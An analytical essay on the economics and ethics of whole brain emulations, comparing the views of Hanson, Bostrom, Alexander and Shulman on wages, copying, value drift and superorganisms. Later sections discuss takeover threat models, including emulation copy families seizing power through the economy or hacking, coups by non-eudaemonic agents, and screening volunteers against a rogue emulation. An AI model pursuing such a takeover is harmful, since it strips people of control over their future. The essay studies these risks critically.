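Hanson set out the economic argument in 1994. Copying lowers the value of most people's future wages, but it raises the total value of all wealth, including land, shares and the emulations' own earning power. That larger total could be divided so that almost everybody is better off. Suppose a woman's future wages are worth $700,000 and she owns $300,000 of shares. If her wages become worthless, her shares must grow 3.3-fold to make up the loss. Assuming she spends nothing, this takes less than two months if they double monthly, a little over two and a half years if they double every 18 months, and about 15 years if they grow by 8.6% a year.

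If voters demand action on behalf of people without enough shares, Hanson thinks politicians should tax emulations and copying and pay the proceeds to those who lose out. This would slow the growth in wealth, whereas a ban would prevent it. He notes in a footnote that, per head, the tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich. He also thinks a very heavy tax would be unwise because it might turn emulations against everybody else, and he concedes that political systems often fail to reach such bargains. So the argument from wealth shows that a good outcome for biological humans is affordable, but not that anyone would provide it.

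The emulations would be poor, but Hanson argues that this wouldn't be bad from their point of view, because somebody who makes many copies of herself has shown that she prefers many poorer lives to one richer one. Parents make a similar choice when they give up money and leisure for children. Selection would also favor people who value life even when it is hard, since they would copy themselves most at low wages. Most of their copies would remember agreeing to the work beforehand, and Hanson expects them to be more grateful for existing than people are now.

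This deserves some weight, at least for the first volunteers, who would choose with ordinary human attitudes. It is less persuasive for their distant successors, because a process that selects workers for their willingness would produce willing workers whether or not their lives were good. Hanson expects investors to look for people with "the most extreme and pliable values", because they are the most likely to repay their loans. He adds that somebody might try to speed up the process with drugs or even torture, restarting the subject from the same saved state after each attempt. He doesn't advocate this, and suspects that ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary.

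Hanson also argues that delay would make the transition harsher. Computers would keep improving during a ban, so when it ended, or one country broke it, the first emulations could run faster and copy themselves more cheaply than they could have earlier. A few families might then take nearly all the jobs before anyone else could compete. The change would also be more sudden, with a greater risk of war and unrest.

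In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson considers which of three necessary technologies might arrive last. If cheap computers arrive last, people see the transition coming and many can take part. If brain scanning arrives last, they see it coming but few can take part. If models of brain cells arrive last, few can take part and the transition also takes people by surprise. He recommends speeding up research on cell models so that they don't arrive last.

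The world seems to be heading for the last of these cases, since computing power is now a smaller obstacle than modelling neurons. By Hanson's reasoning, that makes the research more urgent. But he focuses on the harms of delay and says little about its benefits. Extra years would let people move their savings from property into shares, and let legislatures decide what rights copies have before there are a billion of them.

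Hanson argued in 1994 that emulations should live and work among biological humans, and that banishing them to space or the oceans, or treating them as property, would be dangerous, because violence is more common between groups that live apart. Short people could in principle kill all the tall people tonight, he wrote, but they don't, partly because some of their best friends are tall and partly because nobody knows which group would be next. This advice is hard to reconcile with his later forecast, in which biological humans live far from the emulations' cities and think a thousand times more slowly, and so would have little chance to befriend the residents.

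### Changing values and the "dream time"

Hanson expects readers to find the emulations' way of life offensive, and he thinks they should distrust that reaction. In the book's *Introduction* he says that each great change in how people made a living also changed their values. Foragers enforced norms against bragging, hoarding and open dominance. Stronger religions and pressure to conform helped farmers accept inequality, war and tedious work. Industry made people rich enough to resist some of that pressure, and they drifted back towards foragers' tastes for leisure, tolerance and self-direction. Emulations would be poor, so they would move back towards farmers' values, such as honour, hierarchy, religion and hard work. People in each era think their own ways are better, but Hanson attributes most of the difference in values between eras to circumstances and much less to moral progress.

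If Hanson is right that people's values mostly reflect their circumstances, then neither a modern reader's disgust nor the emulations' approval is good evidence of whether the emulations' world is good or bad. Knowing why people came to reject slavery likewise doesn't settle whether they were right. Hanson asks only that readers try hard to see this world as its residents would before disowning them.

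Incomes have risen in recent centuries only because output has grown faster than population, and in *This is the Dream Time* Hanson argues that this can't last. If income doubled once a century, in a million years it would grow by a factor of 10^3000, while our galaxy has about 10^70 atoms. Population, however, can keep growing until resources run out. Most rich societies now have few children, but Hanson points to exceptions such as the Hutterites, a religious group who averaged nine children per family for a century. A group that starts as one person in a million and grows at that rate would outnumber a stable population within ten generations, provided the children stay and have equally large families. Hanson expects that, unless a strong central power prevents it, most of our distant descendants will live near subsistence, as nearly all animals have and as most humans did before the industrial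 era.

On this view, our own age is unusual because people are rich enough to survive acting on false beliefs. They spend much of their wealth on impressing one another and on entertainment that their instincts can't resist, and little of it on having descendants. Hanson calls such behaviour "maladaptive", meaning that it neither maximises the number of descendants nor spreads the culture that produces it. An emulation economy would end this unusual period early, because copying would let population catch up with output in months.

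This is quite strong as a forecast, since it depends mostly on arithmetic and on some groups continuing to reproduce faster than others, but it supports acceptance only weakly. Hanson writes that adaptive behaviour may be bad for the world as a whole. Caplan objected that no middle-class parents would be comforted to hear that their child's coming poverty was the usual fate of animals. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that calling the history "worth remembering", as he had, was not the same as telling people not to worry, and that it wasn't his job to make readers like the emulations' world.

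Hanson's recent writing is less serene. In *Dreamtime Drift*, which looks back on the essay after 15 years, he says he let the subject of delusions distract him and didn't think enough about how hard and painful a return to adaptive behaviour might be. He now writes mostly about "cultural drift", the idea that a single world culture under weak selection develops habits that harm it. The Generalist's *Modern Meditations* (2025) reports the same concern and links it to falling fertility. Hanson warns on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, that civilisations may keep rising and falling unless people find ways to adapt other than mass death and fragmentation. He doesn't withdraw his verdict on emulations in these pieces, but he does concede that selection can be a brutal way of correcting mistakes.

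### The scores he gave Caplan

Caplan pressed Hanson to put numbers on his values, using a scale on which 0 is the worst case and 10 the best.

| Future | Hanson's score |
|---|---|
| Humans continue without any artificial minds until they die out naturally | 2 |
| Civilisation reaches the emulation stage | 5 |
| The same, but biological humans die out a year later | 4.9 |

Hanson gave the 5 to the whole future, not just to the emulations' way of life. He explained that reaching the emulation stage gives civilisation a decent chance of continuing further. Most of the value may therefore lie in what comes afterwards.

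If one treats the differences between the scores as quantities of value, as Hanson does, reaching the emulation stage adds 3 points and the survival of biological humans adds 0.1, a thirtieth as much. If biological humans will certainly die out unless governments adopt a protective policy, but the policy risks preventing artificial minds altogether, then by Hanson's numbers it is worth adopting only if that risk is below about 3%. Above that, the expected loss from staying at 2 outweighs the 0.1 gained.

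Caplan was appalled, and wrote that human extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened and that no number of emulations could make up for it. Hanson replied that he had called it a "HUGE harm", since a fiftieth of the value of the entire future is an enormous amount. It is still small relative to the total value he thinks is at stake.

Much of the disagreement is about consciousness. Hanson reports in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that Caplan doesn't think robots can be conscious, and on that view the future that scores 4.9 contains nobody. But someone who accepts that emulations are conscious can still reject the score. The extinction of biological humans within a year would mean billions of deaths. Many people think killing someone is a wrong that creating another happy person doesn't cancel, and Hanson's single total doesn't count that wrong separately.

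The scores also omit the comparison that matters most for policy, between a competitive emulation economy and one that limits copying or guarantees leisure. They only compare an emulation economy with a future that has no artificial minds, so somebody could agree with all three numbers and still want strict regulation. Hanson came closer to addressing this in comments on *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a discussion of the proposal that humanity should pause and settle its values before doing anything irreversible. He said the world of his book probably contains more of what he values than today's world does. He also said he would prefer an unconstrained version of it to an eternal pause, which is still a comparison between two extremes.

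When asked for reasons to accept such an economy, Hanson usually points to the number of emulations who would find their lives worth living, and to the kind of people they would be. The psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander feared that competition would eventually remove everything of value from workers. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that the people we most admire today tend to be workaholics, Alexander among them, so it is odd to find value only in their leisure. He granted that worrying about what would be lost is reasonable, and offered no long-term assurances.

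### Forecasting a failure of control

Someone who accepts Hanson's economics can still object that he treats a failure of social control as inevitable. A reader of *This is the Dream Time* raised this objection about fertility, arguing that rulers restrict reproduction where it causes trouble, especially for themselves, so it is strange to assume universal freedom to reproduce.

Hanson anticipated the objection in a passage of his book that Caplan quotes at Econlib. He looks first for what is likely to happen if nobody makes a special effort to avoid it, because people can't sensibly choose which way to push the future until they know where it is heading. He adds that his book breaks a taboo. Once people regard something as a problem for society to solve, he says, they are allowed to discuss the consequences of failure only to frighten one another into trying harder.

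This is a good defence of the forecast as a baseline. To recommend acceptance, though, Hanson also needs to show that attempts at control would fail or do more harm than good. He argues that selection requires only variation and unequal rates of reproduction, so stopping it would take forceful control of almost all reproduction worldwide. Half measures might make things worse. A legal cap on copying would favour the families best at evading it, and allocating copying rights by political power would favour those best at getting and keeping power. Enforcement would also need intensive surveillance. Hanson considers such coordination far beyond present abilities, though not impossible in principle.

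That argument works best against a plan to halt selection forever. A government that wanted to protect one generation of workers, or to pay biological humans an income while they adjusted, could tolerate some evasion. Hanson's own proposals are similarly limited. Taxing copies, sharing courts with emulations and speeding up research on cell models all assume that people can influence the future a little. In *This is the Dream Time* he went further, and wrote that a few decisions about coordination in our age might permanently change our descendants' options.

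## The case that competition would remove what people value

Hanson's scores put much of the future's value after the emulation stage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that competition might leave little of value after that stage. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004) describes how a society could keep growing richer and more complex while every kind of being that people care about disappears. He thinks the evidence supports only agnosticism about whether this will happen, and that many people are too confident it won't.

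Bostrom calls this overconfidence the Panglossian view, after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. The Panglossian expects further evolution to bring further improvement because evolution produced minds, language and reason, and technology then made lives longer and richer. Bostrom replies that this progress may have been luck. Suppose that on 99.9% of the planets where life begins, it dies out before anyone evolves who can wonder about its origins. Everyone who does wonder would still live on one of the lucky planets and see a long record of progress. We would see that record whether progress was likely or not, so it isn't evidence either way.

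This reasoning applies only to the steps that were necessary for observers to exist. It gives no reason to discount the last two centuries of rising living standards, because people were already wondering about their origins before then. Bostrom's reply to that evidence is simply that a trend can end when the conditions behind it change.

### The argument in steps

Bostrom doesn't number his premises, but his argument runs roughly as follows:

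1. Once people can copy and modify minds, many variants will exist, including some that put everything they have into gaining resources and multiplying.
2. In that economy, consciousness, love, play and art may use up resources without bringing any in.
3. If so, minds without them will gain resources and multiply faster than "eudaemonic agents", Bostrom's term for minds that are conscious and spend some of their resources on things they value for their own sake.
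4. Markets would not reliably protect eudaemonic agents.
5. Therefore, if consciousness and play don't pay and nobody coordinates to change the outcome, eudaemonic agents will die out or end up with a tiny share of the world's resources.

Ruthless variants would almost certainly exist. Checking each copy against the original could prevent random errors, but learning, new ideas and new combinations of abilities would still change people in unexpected ways. Bostrom adds that some people alive today would happily make many copies of themselves and give up leisure if that helped them multiply. Hanson's example of contract lawyers illustrates how few such people would be needed.

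The premise about costs is the weakest. Bostrom says we have no strong reason to think it true or false. He gives two scenarios in which it would be true and criticises the usual reasons for thinking it false.

### Minds that outsource themselves

In the scenario he calls "The Mindless Outsourcers", neuroscientists learn to isolate individual faculties of an emulation and connect them to faculties taken from others. These modules work together best if they follow a common standard, so standards spread. An emulation that needs to do its accounts can then rent an arithmetic module instead of knowing arithmetic. Later it rents a language module to put its thoughts into words, and finally an executive module that reads its goals and runs its life. Some emulations prefer to do their own thinking, as some people prefer to grow their own vegetables, but they are less efficient and gradually lose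 out to the others.

This assumes that the most efficient unit of thought is smaller than a person, or at least organised very differently. Bostrom refers readers to the economics of the firm, beginning with Ronald Coase's 1937 paper, but doesn't apply it himself. Coase asked why firms employ people when they could buy each task on the market, and answered that buying has costs of its own, such as finding a supplier and agreeing on terms. By the same logic, an emulation would outsource a faculty when

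p + c < h,

where p is the price of having a module do the task, c is the cost of explaining the task and using the answer, and h is the cost of doing it internally. For long division, c is close to zero. For deciding whether to trust a colleague, the explanation might include most of what the emulation knows about people, and c could easily exceed the saving.

Bostrom accepts that a mathematics module might have to fit one particular language module, and that both might have to fit one particular executive module. Trade in modules would then hardly work. But he sees no good reason to be confident that modules depend on each other so closely. Human-like minds may be efficient only when they run on brains, which can't duplicate a faculty or send rich signals directly to other brains. Without those limits, the best designs might look nothing like a human mind.

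The scenario also requires a further assumption, that consciousness would disappear. People have outsourced arithmetic to calculators for decades without becoming any less conscious. Even if emulations outsourced their decisions too, the resulting network of modules might itself be conscious. Bostrom compares such networks to companies and states, which most people assume have no experiences beyond those of their members. The comparison is loose, because employees communicate mostly in words, while modules might exchange signals as rich as those within a brain. A functionalist could expect some of these networks to be conscious and others not. Bostrom presents the "uninhabited society" only as something we can imagine, and he does not derive it from a theory of consciousness. He does not object to machines replacing biological humans, provided the machines are conscious and their welfare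 matters.

### Workers who only work

In the other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", workers remain conscious but do nothing they value for its own sake. Bostrom lists humour, love, games, art, sex, dancing, conversation, philosophy, food, friendship, parenting and sport among the things that arguably give human life meaning. Perhaps none of them would help an emulation compete. The most successful workers might do intense, repetitive work without a break to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

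This scenario requires much less neuroscience, because employers could mostly achieve it by choosing which people to copy, without taking a mind apart. But it works only if someone who wants nothing except work can do the job at least as well as someone with friends and hobbies. That seems plausible for checking invoices and less plausible for designing a product that other people will enjoy, so the scenario depends partly on what kind of work the economy would need. Bostrom doesn't try to forecast what kind that would be.

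### Why present pleasures are a poor guide

Bostrom argues that play and friendship were useful to our ancestors, but that our evolved taste for them doesn't show they are useful now. He says humans are in "evolutionary disequilibrium", meaning that our inherited tastes no longer maximise the number of our descendants. For example, a man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, and hardly anyone does. Bostrom also cites a twin study in which university-educated women had 35% lower reproductive success than women with less than seven years of schooling.

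He expects that people would eventually evolve a direct desire for descendants or a strong dislike of contraception if technology and society stayed as they are. Cultures that encourage large families might instead spread before genes had time to change, much as Hanson argues in his essay on the "dream time".

Settling space would not postpone scarcity for long. Bostrom notes that even if colonists spread in every direction at the speed of light, the rate at which they gained resources would grow only with the square of the time elapsed. Between year 10 and year 100, that rate would rise 100-fold, while a population that doubled every year would grow by a factor of about 10^27.

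Disequilibrium can't fully explain dancing and joking, though, because our Pleistocene ancestors presumably did both, and many animals put on extravagant displays. A common explanation is that such behaviour is a hard-to-fake signal. Only a fit peacock can sustain an enormous tail, so peahens that prefer large tails get fit mates. Wit and musical skill may similarly advertise a healthy brain. If emulations also needed to advertise their qualities, art and humour, and perhaps even consciousness, might survive for that purpose.

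Bostrom can't rule this out, but he gives three reasons for doubt:

- **Reproduction would change.** Many displays in nature exist to attract mates, and emulations would not need mates to make copies.
- **Cheaper proof might exist.** Lenders already rely on bank statements more than on designer suits. Auditors might one day inspect a mind directly and certify its abilities.
- **Costly displays are often worthless or harmful.** The Kwakiutl chiefs of the American Northwest competed by destroying their own wealth in public, and gang members prove their toughness by fighting.

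The argument that emulations could prove their qualities more easily is stronger than Bostrom's example of direct inspection suggests. An auditor who couldn't interpret an emulation's code could still run a copy of it for a week's trial and measure its work. Employers could also judge a new copy by the record of other copies of the same person. Emulations might still joke because they enjoyed it, but they would have less need to joke to get hired.

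### Extinction and a shrinking share

Bostrom distinguishes two meanings of "outcompeted". Eudaemonic agents might lose what they own and die out, as a species usually does when a rival takes over its habitat. Or they might survive indefinitely, perhaps without falling in number, while their share of the world's wealth keeps shrinking.

Suppose eudaemonic agents begin with 99% of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows by 2% a year because they spend part of their income on music and holidays. Their competitors begin with the other 1%, reinvest everything and grow their wealth by 4% a year. After 500 years, the eudaemonic agents are almost 20,000 times richer than when they started, but they own only 0.6% of the world's wealth. The growth rates are invented, but any lasting difference between them would eventually have the same effect.

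Many people would be content with that outcome. Bostrom calls it a disaster because the competitors would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported worthwhile lives. His judgement makes more sense to somebody who cares how many good lives the future contains than to somebody who cares mainly about those already living. Later in the paper, he allows that non-eudaemonic agents could do more good than harm if they made the economy large enough. For example, robots without feelings might own property and still make eudaemonic agents richer by trading with them. A falling share is then harmful only if eudaemonic agents would have had more without the competition.

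### Why markets might not protect eudaemonic agents

Bostrom considers the objection that no policy is necessary because people who value conscious and playful lives can spend their own money on them, just as people today decide for themselves how much to save and how much to spend on enjoyment. He gives three reasons why this might not work.

Property might not be secure. Non-eudaemonic agents could seize what others own in a coup, take it gradually through small thefts, or persuade governments to pass laws in their favour. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but Bostrom expects them to lose more than they gained because they would be less productive. Even if courts protected all existing property, nobody yet owns the rest of the galaxy, and the most single-minded colonists might reach it first.

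Bostrom qualifies this by arguing that in a war over resources, eudaemonic agents and their competitors would probably join shifting alliances with one another rather than form two opposing camps. Advanced minds might be able to commit themselves to an ally permanently and prove that they had done so. Eudaemonic agents who ended up on the winning side could then be safe for good. So less efficient agents wouldn't always be eliminated, as less efficient plants might be, though Bostrom considers war a costly and risky way to find out whether eudaemonic agents would survive.

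People's preferences might also change. Eudaemonic values would last only if their holders lived forever without changing their minds, if they passed the values on undiluted to nearly all their descendants, or if as many minds acquired the values as lost them. If 1% of eudaemonic agents lost their taste for anything but work in each generation and nobody gained such a taste, about 37% would still have it after 100 generations and 5% after 300. An emulation could guard against this with what Bostrom calls a safety pact. Before changing itself, it would give a trusted copy authority to undo any changes the original would not have approved beforehand.

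Finally, people might leave it to others to pay for the survival of eudaemonic agents. If everyone wants such agents to exist in the distant future, their existence is a public good, because everyone benefits from it whether or not they contributed. Suppose a million people each value it at $1,000, and a fund to secure it would cost each person $100. They would all be better off if everyone paid. But if one person's contribution improves the chance of success by only a millionth, it is worth a tenth of a cent to her, so she keeps her $100, and if everyone reasons the same way, the fund gets nothing.

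Free riding seems the least serious of these problems for eudaemonic agents who are already alive, since a music lover needs no public fund to listen to music. It matters more for the distant future, which no one alive today can buy alone. Changing preferences are harder to dismiss, because a small loss in each generation is enough to remove what people value, even without theft or neglect. Bostrom proposes taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic minds, but he thinks only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could sustain this policy.

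### What *Superintelligence* adds

Bostrom returned to the subject in chapter 11 of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he considers how workers would feel as well as what they would do. *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), an excerpt from the chapter, argues that we can't tell how they would feel by imagining ourselves in their place. Investors could adjust an emulation's mood with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery. Competition would push investors towards whichever mood produced the most work, and which mood that would be is an empirical question.

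Bostrom thinks surveys in which most people call themselves happy don't show whether emulated workers would be happy, because a disposition that helped hunter-gatherers on the savanna may not help edited minds in a virtual office. Cheerfulness may have evolved partly to signal good health and good allies. If so, humans may be happier than efficiency requires, and employers could have reason to remove the surplus. Anxious workers fixated on avoiding mistakes might get more done than cheerful ones prone to flights of fancy. He asks readers to imagine running up a steep treadmill with aching muscles, when the next break is almost 50 years away and will also be their death.

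The worst outcomes in the 2004 paper were empty or impoverished worlds, and a world of suffering workers would be worse than an empty one. But Bostrom also describes emulations free from illness and injury, working in mountaintop palaces or beside a lagoon, and says the era could be "quite paradisiacal" if joyful eagerness turned out to be the most productive mood. He claims only that we don't know which outcome to expect, so he thinks it would be valuable for somebody to keep the power to intervene, and for workers to be able to end their lives if life became permanently unbearable.

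The chapter also questions whether better-paid workers would benefit from their pay. According to *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's summary and discussion, Bostrom thinks digital workers might live much like slaves even if they were legally free, and that selection might make them like it. One participant found it fanciful to select workers for their willingness to donate everything to their employers, since people near subsistence have almost nothing to donate. That objection is fair for an unregulated market, but it is weaker if a law raised wages, because employers would then gain from choosing workers who gave the extra money back.

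The chapter's bleakest possibility is again the loss of consciousness. If artificial intelligence replaced emulations, or if emulations modified themselves beyond recognition, even pleasure and pain might disappear, because a mind could pursue explicit goals without feeling anything. Bostrom calls the result a "Disneyland without children", a rich and technologically advanced world with nobody to enjoy it.

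### Alexander's version and Hanson's answer

Scott Alexander is less cautious than Bostrom. Slate Star Codex Abridged's *Growing Children For Bostrom’s Disneyland* (2014) reprints an essay in which he says he is "pretty sure" that harsh competition, combined with the ability to edit minds, *necessarily* removes everything that isn't maximally productive. He lists love, family, art and hobbies as likely losses. He doesn't defend the word "necessarily" at any length, and he warns that the second half of the essay is "total crackpottery". (It suggests that new life might evolve out of patterns in the economy itself.)

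Alexander made a more careful case in his 2016 Slate Star Codex review of *The Age of Em*. It begins with the "Ascended Economy", an idea he attributes to the philosopher Nick Land, though he says he may have misread him. Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to help humanity, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother wants to drive her child to football practice. The company then replaces the workers with robots and the inventor and chief executive with algorithms. Its shareholders become banks that exist only to increase their own value, and its customers become lorries carrying raw materials to other companies like it. Each change is profitable and the company keeps growing, but by the end it no longer does anything for anyone.

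Alexander sees Hanson's emulation economy as an early stage of this process. He imagines a spectrum that runs from today's world, through emulations with leisure and then emulations without it, to the Ascended Economy. Editing emulated brains would push workers along this spectrum, and he thinks it wouldn't require much understanding of the brain, just as someone who can't write a web page can often change its background colour by trial and error. Researchers could test each change on thousands of copies of an emulation and restore any they damaged, without the practical and legal obstacles that limit experiments on living brains.

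Hanson suggests that emulations might suppress their sexual desires to save time. In the Slate Star Codex review, Alexander expects this to happen almost immediately and describes two further changes. Employers could apply the effects of a stimulant only to the parts of the brain that sustain attention, so that workers' minds never wandered. They could also control workers' reward centres directly, which Alexander considers more abject than slavery. Workers altered in both ways might never think, or want to think, about anything except the current task. Alexander sees almost no interesting difference between a world of such workers and one with no people in it, and isn't sure what it would mean to call them conscious.

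Alexander admits that a utilitarian would find it hard to object if the workers were really happy. He still objects, arguing that people have complicated values beyond comfort and security, and that he is entitled to defend his own even if they are provincial and arbitrary. He would resist losing what he values even if the future's inhabitants were content, whereas Bostrom asks whether the future will contain anything of value.

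Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that Alexander underestimates how useful ordinary human habits are. Workers who take breaks get more done, and Hanson doubts that motivation is the only reason. A wandering mind may notice a problem or an opportunity that a focused one would miss. Employees who attend only to their tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships and understand office politics, and love and sex help people form relationships. These habits evolved because they helped our ancestors compete, so Hanson expects employers to repair and reuse them before trying to design a mind from scratch.

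This is a good answer to the claim that competition *must* strip workers of everything but attention. It applies best to managers, negotiators and others who keep running for years. But in Hanson's own forecast, short-lived copies do most of the work, and they have little use for romance or office politics. They would inherit these interests from longer-lived originals that needed them, but an employer could look for ways to switch them off.

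Hanson's other reply, that people admire workaholics such as Alexander, doesn't fully answer the objection. Alexander was describing workers who couldn't think about anything but work, while someone else controlled what they found rewarding. He presumably wrote his long essays partly because he enjoyed it, and Bostrom would count that as eudaemonic activity even if it looks like work.

Hanson limits his defence to the early emulation era, and he defends love and daydreaming because they are useful. If they stopped being useful, his argument would give employers no reason to keep them. A commenter on *Alexander on Age of Em* described the incentive to keep looking for savings. An emulation that did the same job with 10% less processing power could take over a whole industry, and its designers might charge a licence fee of 5% of wages. In the earlier example, where hardware costs $2 an hour,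 the saving would be 20 cents an hour, ten times the hourly cost of training shared among 10,000 copies. The licence fee would take about half of that saving. Employers would save the same amount whether the processing removed had supported the sense of smell or affection for friends.

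## The case that copies of one mind would act as one body

Hanson, Bostrom and Alexander mostly imagine emulations as individuals who compete for work, but Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour groups. He uses "superorganism" for a group of related emulations whose members will each sacrifice themselves for shared aims, much as bees do for the hive. A family of copies is not automatically a superorganism, because copies of a selfish person would each put themselves first.

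### What a group gains if its members accept deletion

People's output varies a good deal with tiredness, distraction and boredom. An operator could save an emulation's state regularly, pick the saved state in which it worked best, and start a copy from it for each short task. When the copy finished, the operator would delete it and run another fresh copy on the same hardware.

Hanson's short-lived copies triple the work that hardware can do because they work without resting. If each copy also started from the worker's best hour, when she did 50% more than in an average hour, the gain would be 4.5-fold. These figures are only illustrative, but Shulman also expects a severalfold gain for tasks that take less than about an hour. For a longer job, the operator would save a new state once the emulation had read the relevant papers, then divide the remaining work among copies of that state.

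This gain comes only once, whereas gains from better training could accumulate. An operator could train a thousand copies of one emulation, each on a different version of a course, then test them, keep the best and delete the rest. If the results have a standard deviation of 5%, the best of the thousand will usually do about 16% better than the average. The operator could then use that copy as the starting point for the next round.

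The method is expensive. If one course costs $1 million, a thousand cost $1 billion. Spread over a million copies that each work 5,000 hours, the $1 billion adds 20 cents to the cost of an hour's work. Over 10,000 copies, it adds $20. With hardware at $2 an hour, a 16% gain is worth 32 cents an hour, so only a very large copy family would recover the cost of the experiment.

In Shulman's account, experimenters could also alter the software to imitate drugs, surgery or different genes. He expects most alterations to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, so experimenters would need to be free to delete the failed copies. Some discoveries would work only on copies of the same person, which would widen the lead of whichever family of copies had experimented most.

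Saved states could also keep a group's motives constant. Experience may change what people care about, so a copy that is loyal today may not be loyal in ten years. But the operators could examine one saved state exhaustively, using psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of its software. Every copy started from that state would begin with the motives they had checked, and the copies would consent to being deleted before those motives had time to change.

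Shulman thinks some people already hold views that would lead them to consent to deletion. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought she dies. The question concerned a successor, not a sibling copy that outlives her, so the result supports Shulman only loosely. Others might regard deletion as death and accept it anyway, as a soldier may accept dying for her country. As with Hanson's contract lawyers, a few such people would be enough.

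Even an emulation that cares only about its own successors has a reason to make them care about one another. Suppose it is about to split into two copies and cares equally about both. It would want either copy to give up an hour whenever that saved the other copy three hours, and it might use training to make sure they would.

### From a small advantage to the whole market

A worker who is 5% less productive than her rivals earns a little less in a rich economy, but can't pay for her hardware in one where wages only just cover it. Suppose hardware rents for $2 an hour and an ordinary emulation earns $2 for an hour's work. A new lineage gets 5% more done, so each of its copies earns $2.10, and it pays to rent more hardware and start more copies. The extra supply lowers the price of labour until the new copies only break even. By then, ordinary emulations earn about $1.90 an hour, 10 cents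 less than their hardware costs. Some can live on savings for a while, but the rest lose their hardware to the newcomers. This could happen quickly, because nobody has to build new hardware. Shulman concludes that superorganisms could come to make up most of the emulation population in an unregulated market.

The result depends on wages being very close to subsistence. If wages stayed 50% above the cost of hardware, ordinary emulations could make up for a 5% handicap by taking less time off.

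A lineage that copied itself as much as it could would dominate the market but earn nothing, leaving no money for further experiments. Software companies use patents and copyright to prevent unlimited copying of their products. Shulman expects copying to be much harder to prevent with emulations, because labour is a far larger part of business costs than any program is today, so people would be more tempted to steal a skilled worker.

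A group with a shared purpose could limit its own copying. If the new lineage stopped when the price of labour was just below $2, rivals would still be unable to cover their costs. A million of its copies, each working 5,000 hours a year, would then make a profit of nearly $500 million a year. Hanson suggested in 1994 that copy families might limit their numbers centrally. Shulman adds that the members would comply without a court to make them, because none of them wants the money for herself.

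Shulman argues that a country that banned these practices might soon fall behind one that allowed them. If two economies start out equal, and one doubles every four weeks and the other every five, the faster one is about six times as large after a year. If they instead double every 18 months and every 22.5 months, it is only about 10% larger after a year. So this step of the argument relies heavily on growth being as fast as Hanson expects, and there is little evidence for that.

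### A war that deters only one side

Shulman next imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction, one made up of superorganisms and the other of individuals who care mainly about themselves. Either could destroy the other completely by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants.

The individuals have a strong reason not to attack, because striking first would give each of them a 90% chance of death. Someone who cared only about surviving would support a first strike only if she thought the other side was more than 90% likely to attack, since being attacked would certainly kill her.

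A member of a superorganism cares whether enough copies remain to pursue the group's aims. The surviving tenth could replace the dead as they built new hardware with the spoils of war. Returning to the old numbers would take three and a third doublings, or a little over three months if hardware doubles monthly and about five years if it doubles every 18 months. Shulman writes that for superorganisms the loss would be no worse than everyday deletion and replacement. A threat of retaliation that restrains individuals would therefore not restrain superorganisms.

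Small changes to the example weaken this conclusion. Retaliation would deter a superorganism if the counterattack could destroy every saved state, or so many chip factories that the survivors couldn't rebuild. A superorganism might also have aims that rule out killing its neighbours, since people sacrifice themselves for kind causes as well as cruel ones. The individuals could also store backups in a bunker, and if they thought of being restored from a backup as surviving, they too would find a 90% loss less frightening.

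### Easier to take over, easier to stop competing

Bostrom had warned about runaway competition, and also that emulations with bad values might take over the world. Shulman thinks superorganisms would make the competition easier to stop but a takeover easier to carry out.

Both effects come from a supply of officials who never change their minds. A government could staff its army, police and civil service with billions of copies of one tested saved state and replace each copy after a short period of work. It might have as many of these officials as other residents. With that much supervision, it could enforce a liberal constitution, a ban on dangerous weapons or a permanent tyranny.

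Competing superorganisms would have good reason to want an agreement to limit competition. When falling behind means dropping below subsistence, a group can hardly refuse a change that raises output, even if it may drive members insane or alter their values. Shulman also cites Hanson's worry that rival space colonists would evolve to use nearly all the resources they found to travel faster. Superorganisms could police a treaty against such races, for instance with joint inspection teams, and Shulman thinks it plausible that they would try to form a singleton before dispersing into space.

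But by then competition might already have given them values that people today would find inhuman. Shulman therefore advises choosing, testing and training the first emulations with great care, so that benevolent ones form the first superorganisms and have the most influence over what follows.

Speed might give a careful project time to do this. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon supposes that one side in an arms race to build artificial intelligence has a four-year lead, as the United States had with the nuclear bomb. If its emulations ran 1,000 times faster than people, they would have 4,000 years to design safeguards. Much of that time would be useful only for thinking, since physical experiments would still run at their usual pace. Salamon also warns that a single copy family might use its speed and numbers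 to take over, through the economy or by hacking.

### Choosing the first people

Few people have written about whom to scan first. In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) propose a procedure that borrows from how NASA selects astronauts and from the rules for donors to the Human Genome Project. They would advertise worldwide for volunteers aged 21 to 65, excluding members of the research team, their families, and anyone with a serious brain injury, a conviction for violent crime or one of several psychiatric diagnoses.

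The remaining applicants would take a long and deliberately tedious series of tests. A smaller group would then live with the researchers for as long as the budget allowed, so that the researchers could watch them and the volunteers had time to change their minds. Feygin and colleagues want people who are content, sociable and averse to conflict, and who care more about others' welfare than about power or tradition. Ideally, the researchers would scan a whole team of AI safety researchers at once, as a precaution against one emulation going rogue.

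These are reasonable criteria for an astronaut, but they omit the traits that matter most to Shulman's argument. The procedure doesn't test whether a volunteer would accept deletion or how she would treat a million copies of herself. Feygin and colleagues choose which values to look for partly from research linking values to happiness, which is a poor guide to how someone would use so much power. They also plan to support the donors for life, but present scanning methods require a dead brain.

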